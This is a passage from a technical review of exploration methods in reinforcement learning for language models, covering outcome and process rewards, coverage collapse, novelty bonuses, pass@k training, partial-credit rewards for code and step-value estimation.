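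Replacing $\alpha$ with $\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$ in the formula gives the number of marks needed to reach an overall error of $\varepsilon$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a matching lower bound for base models with a cliff like the one above. Every learner that relies on outcome rewards needs about $1/(\gamma^2\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon))$ marks on some set of problems, so other algorithms can't do much better. Below the cliff, the quantile in their construction is $k^{-N}$, the same as for blind guessing, so the number of marks needed is exponential in the length of the response.

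They also prove a more pessimistic result about pretraining. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ worked examples, any pretraining method can leave a quantile no better than blind guessing. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training alone already achieves an error of $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, learning from outcome rewards therefore either requires too many attempts or is unnecessary. Real problem sets usually include many problems with success rates between these extremes, and the same theory predicts efficient learning on those problems.

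Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu observed both behaviours in a small experiment, in which they trained a linear model to produce sequences of 128 tokens for 32 groups of prompts, with 32 options per token. After pretraining, the likelihood of the correct sequence was below $10^{-12}$ for four groups. Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts each did not improve any of the four, although groups that started with higher likelihoods did improve. Process rewards raised the average for the four groups.

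The evidence from a real language model is weaker. On 500 competition problems, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a higher likelihood quantile than its base model over most of the range, but both had a quantile of zero for the hardest problems. The estimates use 64 attempts per problem, and 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of over 4%. They therefore can't distinguish problems the model could never learn to solve through training from ones that both models solve occasionally.

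### When marking each step makes the difference

A process reward lets the algorithm find a correct response one token at a time. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis, the overseer confirms after each token whether the response so far is correct, and the algorithm redraws only the latest token until it is. The difficulty then depends on the probability of the model's least likely correct token. The number of marks falls from about $(k^N + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ in the worst case to about $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$.

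That contrast might suggest that process rewards always have an enormous advantage. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that it depends on the problem. They consider a learner that moves through a sequence of $H$ states, and measure the difficulty of exploring them by a number called coverability, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. It is small when one fixed mixture of states and actions gives reasonable weight to everything that any candidate policy is likely to visit. If the learner's set of candidate value functions and reward functions is rich enough to include the true ones (the proof also needs a technical closure condition), then outcome rewards suffice to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about

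$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where $d$ measures the size of the candidate sets. Process rewards would save only a factor of about $H$.

The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it selects the most favourable explanation that still fits its data. It follows the corresponding policy for the first $h$ steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. Repeating this for every $h$ shows which steps contributed to the total reward. The algorithm also has to estimate the rewards and the value of each action together. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which the first step is worth 0.20 and the second offers a choice between 0.20 and 0.19. A wrong model values the first step at 0 and the two choices at 0.38 and 0.39. The inferior choice then totals 0.39 under both the true rewards and the wrong model, so a learner that fits rewards separately can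 select the wrong model, keep making that choice, and never collect data that contradicts it.

None of these results gives an efficient way to solve the combination lock. If every partial sequence is its own state and every sequence is a candidate, coverability is $k^N$, so the bound is no better than exhaustive search.

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem, only two steps long, in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse. The secret is a direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space, one of exponentially many well-separated candidates. In the first step the learner picks a candidate $a$. The average rewards for the two steps are

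$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\max(0, \langle a, v\rangle - b) + \langle a, v\rangle + 1\big], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - \langle a, v\rangle\big].$$

The second reward shows how close $a$ is to $v$, so a learner that sees it can find the secret in a number of attempts proportional to $d^2$. In the total, the two $\langle a, v\rangle$ terms cancel. With the threshold $b$ set at 2/3, the total averages 2/3 for every wrong candidate and 7/9 for the right one. A learner that sees only totals can't tell how close a wrong candidate is, so it has to search through the candidates, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$.

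The cancellation is artificial, but it shows that an outcome reward can lose information carried by individual steps. Process rewards have the largest advantage over outcome rewards when the final score leaves out that information.

The comparisons so far assume that the step-by-step marks are accurate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors can accumulate when a learned verifier guides generation. In its example, a response of $H$ letters may use *a* and *b* freely but must avoid *c*. The verifier rules out *c* perfectly but overrates every partial response ending in *a* by a fraction $\varepsilon_V$. Choosing each letter by the verifier's scores then produces a distribution of finished responses whose distance from the correct one grows as $\varepsilon_V\sqrt{H}$. A 10% error substantially distorts responses of a hundred letters.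 The paper's remedy is to let the generator sometimes delete its latest step and try again.

### Marks and samples are different costs

The lower bounds for locks are on the number of marks, but a developer also pays to generate responses. The two costs can differ greatly when an expert has to do the marking. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse them separately.

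They define coverage by comparing the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the best policy $\pi^*_\beta$ that training could reach while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi^*_\beta) = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This quantity is different from coverability, despite the similar symbol. It is roughly the number of responses a developer must draw from the base model to get a high-reward one, so a larger value means worse coverage.

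Their model assumes that differences in reward are linear in $d$ known features of a response. Under that assumption, marking a wrong response also gives information about responses that nobody has sampled, and XPO, an earlier algorithm, needs a number of marks that grows with $d^2$ regardless of coverage. A combination lock is consistent with this result only because describing it with such features, without knowing the key, would take exponentially many of them.

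Generating the responses is another matter. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model, and marks far fewer than all possible responses, can need at least about

$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\pi^*_\beta),\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

samples, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. (The bound holds when $d$ is large enough.) The proof hides a single good response. A trained policy is unlikely to produce it unless its parameters already point almost exactly in the right direction. The algorithm must either search an exponential number of directions or keep sampling the base model until the response turns up.

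They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to both limits. It draws many responses from the base model, but the overseer marks a response only when its features differ enough from those of responses already marked. Poor coverage therefore increases the sampling needed but not the marking. This suits slow expert overseers, though the guarantee depends on having features that predict the reward.

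Some methods explore by changing the training objective, as XPO does by adding a bonus. Another theorem shows that if such a method gathers all its data from policies of the standard form, it cannot both need few marks and run in reasonable time on every problem, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering the base model's responses during generation.

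Coverage can also be much better when measured per token than over whole responses. Foster and colleagues note that a policy may raise the probability of a sequence of $H$ tokens by a factor of $2^H$ while raising each token's probability by at most a factor of 2. They give an algorithm whose computation depends on the smaller, token-level figure, even though the overseer marks only complete responses. The algorithm requires the best policy to be a simple function of the features after every possible beginning, including wrong ones. In a combination lock, all continuations are equally useless after a wrong digit, and the features could capture this only if there were exponentially many of them or if they revealed the key.

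### How training can lose a good start

The guarantee for policy gradient requires the sampling policy to give the correct response a likelihood of at least $\alpha$ throughout training. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu meet this condition by continuing to sample from the original base model. Standard methods sample from the policy being trained, which can become less likely to produce the best responses.

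Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the loss can be severe. They measure coverage by the expected number of attempts needed to see an optimal response, averaged over problems:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward. For any target error $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a single problem on which the base model has $\mathcal{C}_\pi \le 6$, so at least one attempt in six is optimal. Sixteen samples would include an optimal response about 95% of the time. REINFORCE nevertheless needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Early in training, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ itself rises to an exponentially large value, while the average reward improves at every step.

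This collapse happens because REINFORCE changes a response's score in proportion to how often the policy already produces that response. The proof uses exact gradients, a single prompt and a separate parameter for each response, so neither noise nor interference between problems can be the cause. To see how the decline begins, suppose the best response earns 1, a decent one earns 0.9, and thousands of worthless ones earn 0.

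| Response | Reward | Starting probability | After one REINFORCE step, learning rate 0.1 | After one round with a reset reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 16.67% | 16.64% | 22.5% |
| Decent | 0.9 | 50.00% | 50.30% | 61.0% |
| Worthless, combined | 0 | 33.33% | 33.06% | 16.5% |

The decent response starts out three times as common as the best one, so its score rises more than twice as much. Average reward goes up because worthless responses become rarer, but the best response becomes rarer too. In the construction by Huang and colleagues, this continues until the best response has almost disappeared and average reward levels off.

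A common safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from the base model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward pulls it back strongly only after coverage has become exponentially poor.

Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty does work if the developer keeps moving its anchor. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ becomes the new reference, and training aims for

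$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)},$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The best response always has the largest multiplier, so its share can't fall. The last column of the table shows one exact round with $\eta = 1$. If every round were exact, the remaining error after $t$ rounds would be at most $\log \mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}/(\eta t)$, where $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the base model's coverage. With a coverage of 6, about 180 rounds would reduce the error to 0.01.

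Real training only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is close enough, then on most problems every policy along the way produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model. For simplified versions of PPO, the number of gradient steps then grows polynomially, as $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}/\varepsilon^3$. Published training recipes from DeepSeek and the ProRL project already reset the reference periodically, and the theorem offers an explanation of why that helps. The theorem covers only models with frozen features, though, and the construction shows that collapse can happen but not how often it does in practice.

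This kind of collapse also requires graded rewards. If rewards are either 0 or 1, there is only one problem, and each response has its own parameter, a small exact gradient step always raises the success rate. A language model trained on 0-or-1 rewards could still lose coverage through sampling noise or the interference between tasks that Schaul and colleagues studied. Partial credit adds the risk shown in the table, because it rewards responses that are nearly good enough and already more common than the best ones.

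Resetting the reference preserves coverage but can't create it. The number of samples in the guarantee still grows in proportion to $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$, so it is as prohibitive as before for a problem with a success rate of one in a trillion.

### What the worst cases leave out

A lower bound of this kind shows that there is a set of problems on which every algorithm fails, but not that mathematics or programming is such a set. The constructions work by removing anything that would let a learner transfer what it has learned. In the lock, a guess with 19 correct digits gets the same reply as one with none, and opening one lock reveals nothing about the next. The lower bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu likewise assumes a feature space with at least $k/\gamma^2$ dimensions, which allows problems that have little in common.

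Real problems share steps, so a model that learns to factor polynomials on easy exercises becomes more likely to get through that step of a hard problem. Its success rate on the hard problem can rise before it has ever solved it, so a success rate of one in a trillion today doesn't necessarily mean the model will need a trillion attempts to solve it.

*TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the shapes of molecules, gives a simple calculation of how much overlap can help. It uses a series of locks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $T$, each extending the one before. Random exploration of the longest lock alone takes on the order of $2^T$ attempts. Working through the series in order takes on the order of $AT^3$, where $A$ is the number of actions available at each step. For $T = 40$ and two actions, the series takes roughly 130,000 attempts, while random exploration takes roughly a trillion.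 The section on easier problems covers curriculum theory, which concerns when real training has such a series.

Starting an attempt partway through a solution can also shorten the lock, and the section on guided attempts covers the theorems for one such method, PrefixRL. The benefit again depends on the problem. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner given only a set of candidate policies can still need an unmanageable number of attempts, even if it can restart from a well-spread collection of intermediate states. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) builds a similar obstacle by nesting disguised locks inside one another. In both constructions the intermediate states look random to the learner, so it can't tell after a restart whether it is on the right path, although it would know this if it started from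 a prefix of a known correct solution.

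## Rewarding variety and novelty

When a policy almost never samples a correct response, one remedy is to change what it samples by adding an exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for behaviour that is new to the learner. Researchers developed the idea for agents that play video games, some of which also gave almost no reward.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a network of underground rooms. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump from a rope and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never manages this. DQN, the DeepMind system that matched human players on many Atari games in 2015, scored 0.

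The simplest novelty bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, it gets an extra reward proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. In video games, the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) estimated the count from how predictable each screen was given the earlier ones. The agent with this bonus saw 15 rooms in its first 50 million frames, while the same agent without it saw 2.

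Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards novelty without counting visits. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the novelty bonus. An agent trained this way averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the average human player.

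Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019) kept an archive of the places it had reached in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It repeatedly restored a saved game at one of these places, explored from there, and added any new places to the archive. It then trained a policy to reproduce its best runs reliably. Its average score was over 43,000, or over 650,000 with some hand-coded knowledge of the game.

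Novelty worked well here because a small, blurry copy of the screen is enough to tell whether a place is new, and the agent can go back to that place. Novelty also tracks progress, since the agent must survive one room to see a new one.

Returning to an earlier point is easy with a language model, because a developer can paste a partial response into the prompt. But counting how often each exact response has appeared is useless, because nearly every response of a thousand tokens is unique. Tuyls and colleagues reject count-based bonuses for this reason. Novelty is also a poor measure of progress, because the easiest way to write something new is to write nonsense. The methods below differ mainly in which differences between responses they reward.

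### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being undecided about the next token. With $H_t$ for the entropy at position $t$, training maximises

$$J(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big], \qquad H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus.

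This adds randomness everywhere, including where the policy was already right. In the earlier example, a policy that gets each of 40 steps right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. If extra randomness lowers reliability to 72% per step, it succeeds about once in 500,000. Randomness helps only if the solution depends on a few unlikely choices and the rest of the reasoning can tolerate the noise.

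Looser clipping changes how far the policy can move after a success. PPO and GRPO compare each token's new probability with its probability when the rollout was sampled. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ the advantage, the quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A\big).$$

For a successful rollout, the update stops increasing a token's probability once the probability ratio $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. When $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.2, a common setting, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before reaching the limit, while a token with probability 0.9 never reaches it. The limit therefore holds back the unusual tokens that a rare success may depend on. *DAPO* raised $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026)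 adapts the clipping to preserve the gradient from rare correct rollouts. Both methods still need a correct rollout.

### Tests on problems that failed 128 times

Qu and colleagues tried both methods on their hard set, the problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The problems came from DAPO-MATH-17K, OmniMath and AceReason. Training used eight rollouts per problem and a cap of 16,384 tokens. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of eight responses was correct.

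Plain training eventually made about 6% of the problems solvable. Adding an entropy bonus and a KL penalty left that share about the same. Entropy rose sharply early in training, and the model never recovered. Looser clipping did no better, and entropy again grew out of control.

The entropy bonus probably failed because only the bonus and the KL penalty affect the policy update in an all-fail group. If the bonus is the stronger of the two, every such group makes the responses more random, which makes a success less likely.

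The growth in entropy under looser clipping is more surprising, since nothing in that objective rewards randomness. Qu and colleagues attribute it to the rare successes. A successful rollout on a hard problem consists partly of tokens to which the policy assigned low probability. One or two gradient steps are too few to teach the policy the whole sequence, so they disproportionately raise the probability of a few tokens, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe" that mark a change of direction and can lead almost anywhere. The policy then assigns less probability to its usual continuations without having learned the new solution. Its next rollouts are more random, and the process repeats.

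The 6% figure depends heavily on how solvability was measured. In a later comparison, with 16 attempts per problem and a cap of 32,768 tokens, the base model solved 7.4% of the hard set before any training, and plain training raised this to 32.9%. Doubling the number of attempts can at most double pass@k, so the longer cap or a difference in training must explain much of the gap between 6% and 32.9%.

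In the same comparison, the base model's average success rate on the hard set was 0.57%. At that rate, the model has a 48% chance of failing a problem 128 times in a row, so it could probably solve many of these problems, though rarely.

### Training on pass@k

Another way to encourage variety is to judge rollouts as a set. If only the best of $k$ attempts matters, $k$ copies of the same idea are worth no more than one, and the policy has less reason to settle on a single approach. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn this into a rule for groups of $n$ rollouts, $c$ of which are correct:

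$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left(1 - \dfrac{\binom{n-1-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right) & \text{if it is incorrect.} \end{cases}$$

The fraction in brackets is the probability that $k-1$ other rollouts, picked at random from the group, all fail. An incorrect rollout therefore gets credit for the sets in which another rollout succeeds.

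Qu and colleagues applied this rule to their hard set. Increasing $k$ consistently lowered both the share of solvable problems and the average reward.

The reason it can't rescue an unsolved problem follows from the gradient, which Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, write for a single problem as

$$\nabla\, \text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p.$$

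On any one problem, training on pass@k moves the policy in the same direction as plain training, with a different step size. If $p$ is exactly zero, $\nabla p = p\,g^+$ is also zero, and multiplying it by $k$ changes nothing. If $p$ is tiny but nonzero, the pass@k gradient is at most $k$ times the plain one. At $p = 0.0001$ and $k = 8$, it is still only $0.0008\,g^+$, and when every rollout in a group fails, they all still get a reward of 0.

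That explains why pass@k training doesn't help, but not why it did worse than plain training. Qu and colleagues suggest that giving credit to failures shrinks the difference between a success and a failure. How much it shrinks depends on $k$. With one success in a group of eight, the rule gives these rewards:

| $k$ | Reward for the success | Reward for each failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
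| 1 (plain training) | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A moderate $k$ enlarges the difference. But when $k$ equals the group size, every rollout in the group gets the same reward, so subtracting the group average leaves no update even when the group contains a success. Qu and colleagues used groups of eight and give $k = 8$ as an example of a high setting, so part of their negative result may come from setting $k$ equal to the group size.

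Walder and Karkhanis avoid the problem in their experiments by crediting each rollout only with what it adds to a set, so a failure gets 0 and a lone success gets $k/n$, even when $k = n$. They trained Gemma2-9B with 16 rollouts per group on the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. Plain training stalled after solving 12% of the training puzzles at least once. Training with $k = 8$ reached 84%, compared with 25% for the best of several entropy bonuses. On held-out puzzles, the success rate of a single attempt was 27% with $k = 8$ and 2% with plain training.

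This is a much larger benefit than anything in the experiments by Qu and colleagues, but Walder and Karkhanis did not select puzzles that the model always failed. The model must have been able to solve some puzzles from the start, and what it learned on those could help with others. Pass@k training can take advantage of this because it shifts effort between problems. With $k = 8$, the gradient from a problem with a 1% success rate gets a weight of about 7.5, compared with 0.06 for a problem with a 50% success rate.

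Barakat and colleagues prove that pass@k training can lower the average success rate of a single attempt if getting better at hard problems makes the model worse at others. On the MATH benchmark, Gemma2-9B trained with $k = 8$ solved 48.4% of problems within 16 attempts, up from 42.6% with plain training, but its single-attempt accuracy fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. Walder and Karkhanis avoided this loss by starting with $k = 8$ and switching to $k = 1$ after 1,500 steps. This trade-off doesn't always occur. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave each set of $k$ rollouts the reward of its best member and improved pass@k without any loss in single-attempt accuracy.

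### Bonuses from the model's internal representations

A bonus can also compare what responses contain. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and texts with similar content tend to have similar ones. Tuyls and colleagues average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens in response $i$ to get a vector $\bar h_i$. In training, they add a multiple of this bonus to the reward:

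$$b_i = \bar h_i^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \bar h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{G} \bar h_j \bar h_j^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the $G$ responses in the group already cover, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps it invertible. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same vector of length 1, the eighth has a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and $\lambda = 1$. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8, and the eighth gets 1/2.

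They first tested the measure without any training. A model wrote thousands of responses to a question, usually 6,400, and the method chose which ones to send to the verifier, each time picking the response least like those already chosen. This simplified version of SpannerSampling reduces how many responses the verifier must check, but not how many the model must generate. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it improved verifier efficiency by over 50% compared with random selection on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states represent the content of the responses less well.

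The reduction was largest for proteins, where the average number of designs to check before finding a plausible one fell from 240 to 7. These checks used computer-predicted quality scores in place of the laboratory work that real evaluation would require.

In training, the bonus mostly helped when the model had many attempts. Plain GRPO made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse than its base model at large $k$, and the bonus prevented this. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model in 256. This result warrants some caution because Tuyls and colleagues used the same 30 questions for validation and the final test. More varied guessing also raises AIME scores by itself, since uniform guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the right answer within 256 attempts.

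All of this evidence concerns problems that models rarely solve, rather than ones they never solve. Selecting responses from a pool can't produce a correct one if the pool contains none. Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus to steer the choice of each token on 200 of the hardest MATH questions, but they had removed every question that GPT-4o mini failed 1,024 times. Even then, sampling with the bonus solved fewer questions than ordinary sampling until the budget exceeded about 500 attempts. In training, they switched the bonus off for groups in which every response failed, because it hurt performance, so the method does nothing when the overseer's reward provides no signal.

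### Rewarding new strategies

A response can be new in its wording without containing a new idea. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, measured the two kinds of variety separately. Their bonus is random network distillation applied to hidden states from three of the model's layers, and it goes only to correct rollouts:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}],$$

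where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or −1 and $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. When they paid the bonus to every rollout, training became unstable because the model could earn it with new kinds of nonsense.

Adding the bonus directly to *DAPO*'s reward made responses more varied in wording but slightly less accurate at mathematics than ordinary *DAPO*. It also lowered scores on general-knowledge tests below the base model's, a loss that a mathematics reward doesn't measure. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore use two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. The explorer trains with the bonus, and a filter keeps its shortest correct response to each problem, up to 500 in total. The student learns to imitate these responses and then trains on correctness alone.

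On three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, this beat four times as many steps of *DAPO* training in average accuracy and in pass@k for k up to 64. Over several rounds, the student's wording became less varied while its range of strategies and its accuracy increased. Variety of wording, which token-level methods increase most directly, therefore looks like a poor target.

The bonus still needs a correct rollout, as do other designs from 2026. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards novelty only in groups with at least two correct rollouts. *ExTra* (2026) rewards correct responses whose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) differ from earlier ones. When no response in a problem's group is correct, *ExTra* uses a separate mechanism that regenerates responses from a prefix, an approach related to those in the section on guided attempts.

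*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closest to counting rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. It trains a model that answers questions by searching for documents, and it treats each set of retrieved documents as a state. The model earned an extra reward of 0.1 whenever no other attempt in the batch had retrieved the same set, whether or not its answer was correct. With this bonus, four problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable. Training without the bonus produced a larger net gain. The base model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little variety for the bonus to add.

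## Partial credit and step-by-step rewards

Partial credit shows which failed attempts came closest to working, whereas a novelty bonus only makes them more varied. If the overseer grades incomplete or partly correct work, eight failures can get eight different scores, so GRPO can again compare them.

In the earlier example of a 40-step solution, the policy gets each step right 80% of the time, and only about 0.2% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a complete solution. If the overseer can also confirm the result at step 10, about 11% of attempts get that far, and 84% of groups contain at least one of them. Training on this reward makes the first ten steps more reliable, which makes a checkpoint at step 20 easier to reach. Like the clicks of the combination lock, checkpoints reveal partial progress, but the method works only if someone can supply them.

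### Counting the tests a program passes

Programming suits partial credit because a test suite gives a separate result for each test. The usual reward for code is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A developer can replace it with the share of tests passed with almost no extra work.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using DELTA, their benchmark of generated programming problems. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small text language with syntax they invented, so the models could not have learned it in pretraining. In this language, "pullers" remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot based on that colour, and "painters" add a colour at the end.

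In the HAS family, a program must accept a robot if a given run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red, appears anywhere on its tape. The family has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a success rate of 0% even with 128 attempts per problem. In one failed attempt, the model's program checks for the run only at the start of the tape and rejects the robot at the first mismatch. After a mismatch, a correct program has to return to an earlier stage of the match and keep reading.

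Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Training stalled with the pass/fail reward. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fully correct programs stayed below 0.01% of attempts. This may be because a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which the run is absent, so it can score fairly well without detecting anything.

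Sun and colleagues then used the share of tests passed as the reward only during a warm-up, before switching to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the trained model also solved the test problems.

With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.01% gives about one success every 13 steps, or about 35 over the flat stretch, even though it looks like zero on a chart. Pass/fail training can slowly build on these successes, and the resulting curve resembles what the simple model of learning speed predicts. The flat stretch lasted more than a day on the 16 processors that Sun and colleagues used.

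It is less clear how much the warm-up raised the success rate. The model failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 problems, but its average success rate could still have been up to 0.02%, which is higher than the rate measured during the warm-up. The evidence that the warm-up mattered is that performance rose suddenly in training after it, while training without it stalled. The published settings list only one random seed, so the flat stretch might be shorter or longer in another run. The sudden rise is less likely to be a fluke, since it also appeared with Nemotron-14B on HAS and with the Qwen model on other problems.

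Two changes made the rise come earlier. The first saved successful programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. This also slowed convergence, probably because the current policy had not written the saved programs. The second kept this reuse, but also showed the model its failed tests and let it continue writing. The rise came even earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution despite the feedback.

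The warm-up doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family in which the program must put given colours at the front of the tape, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, and no program ever passed them all. Painters can add colours only at the end, so a correct program has to move all the original contents of the tape behind the new colours. Partial credit can reward programs already in the sample, but it doesn't guarantee that training will lead from them to a program that uses this method.

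Related problems can sometimes replace the warm-up. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families and then on either REGEX, which involves matching patterns in the tape, or COMPR, which involves reading the tape as a binary number. After REGEX, the model went on to master HAS, but after COMPR its success rate on HAS stayed low. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but REGEX helped because it requires pattern matching, as HAS does.

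On REGEX, where the model had a small success rate from the start, a 100-step warm-up with partial credit made learning faster and steadier than pass/fail training from scratch. Partial credit can therefore save time even where it isn't needed.

### What carried over to new problems

Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA to test whether the model had learned something reusable. In this part, the model writes a Python function that predicts where a bouncing polygon will be at a given time. The model could already solve some of these problems, so they used only the pass/fail reward. The results therefore concern reinforcement learning in general and don't show that skills transfer when they are learned through partial credit.

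Training used 6,000 problems from six families, each with one complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. After about 200 steps, the success rate jumped to roughly 70%.

| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same families, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same families, easy tier (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Same families, medium tier | 15–50% |
| Same families, hard tier | Below 10% |
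| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions with perfectly periodic motion | Near 0% |

The model succeeded on combinations even though it had almost never solved them before training and had trained only on the separate skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes this easier, since a program can often handle two complications by merging two pieces of simulation code. The periodic problems require a different kind of solution, and training on ordinary bounces didn't produce it.

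### Scoring a step by what follows it

A mathematical argument has no test suite, but a developer can estimate how useful each step was by checking how often the model succeeds from there. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer from the partial solution $s$. The advantage of a step is

$$A(\text{step}) = V(\text{after step}) - V(\text{before step}).$$

If the success rate is 20% before a step and 70% after it, the step scores +0.5. Restating the problem scores about 0, and a sign error scores below 0. A good step gets credit even if the attempt later fails, whereas under GRPO with an outcome reward it would get the same penalty as the mistake that followed.

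PPO relies on a second network to estimate $V$. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that this network was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Their method instead pastes the partial solution back into the prompt, draws nine continuations, and estimates $V$ as the share that succeed. The policy doesn't train on these continuations.

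On mathematics problems, a model with 1.1 billion parameters matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps and a third of the time, even though each step took up to five times as long. A 7-billion-parameter model took about a third less time than with PPO. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the extra sampling grows with the number of points at which the developer measures $V$.

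Kazemnejad and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on the training sets. On a problem the policy almost never solves, every continuation usually fails both before and after each step, so each step's estimated advantage is $0 - 0 = 0$.

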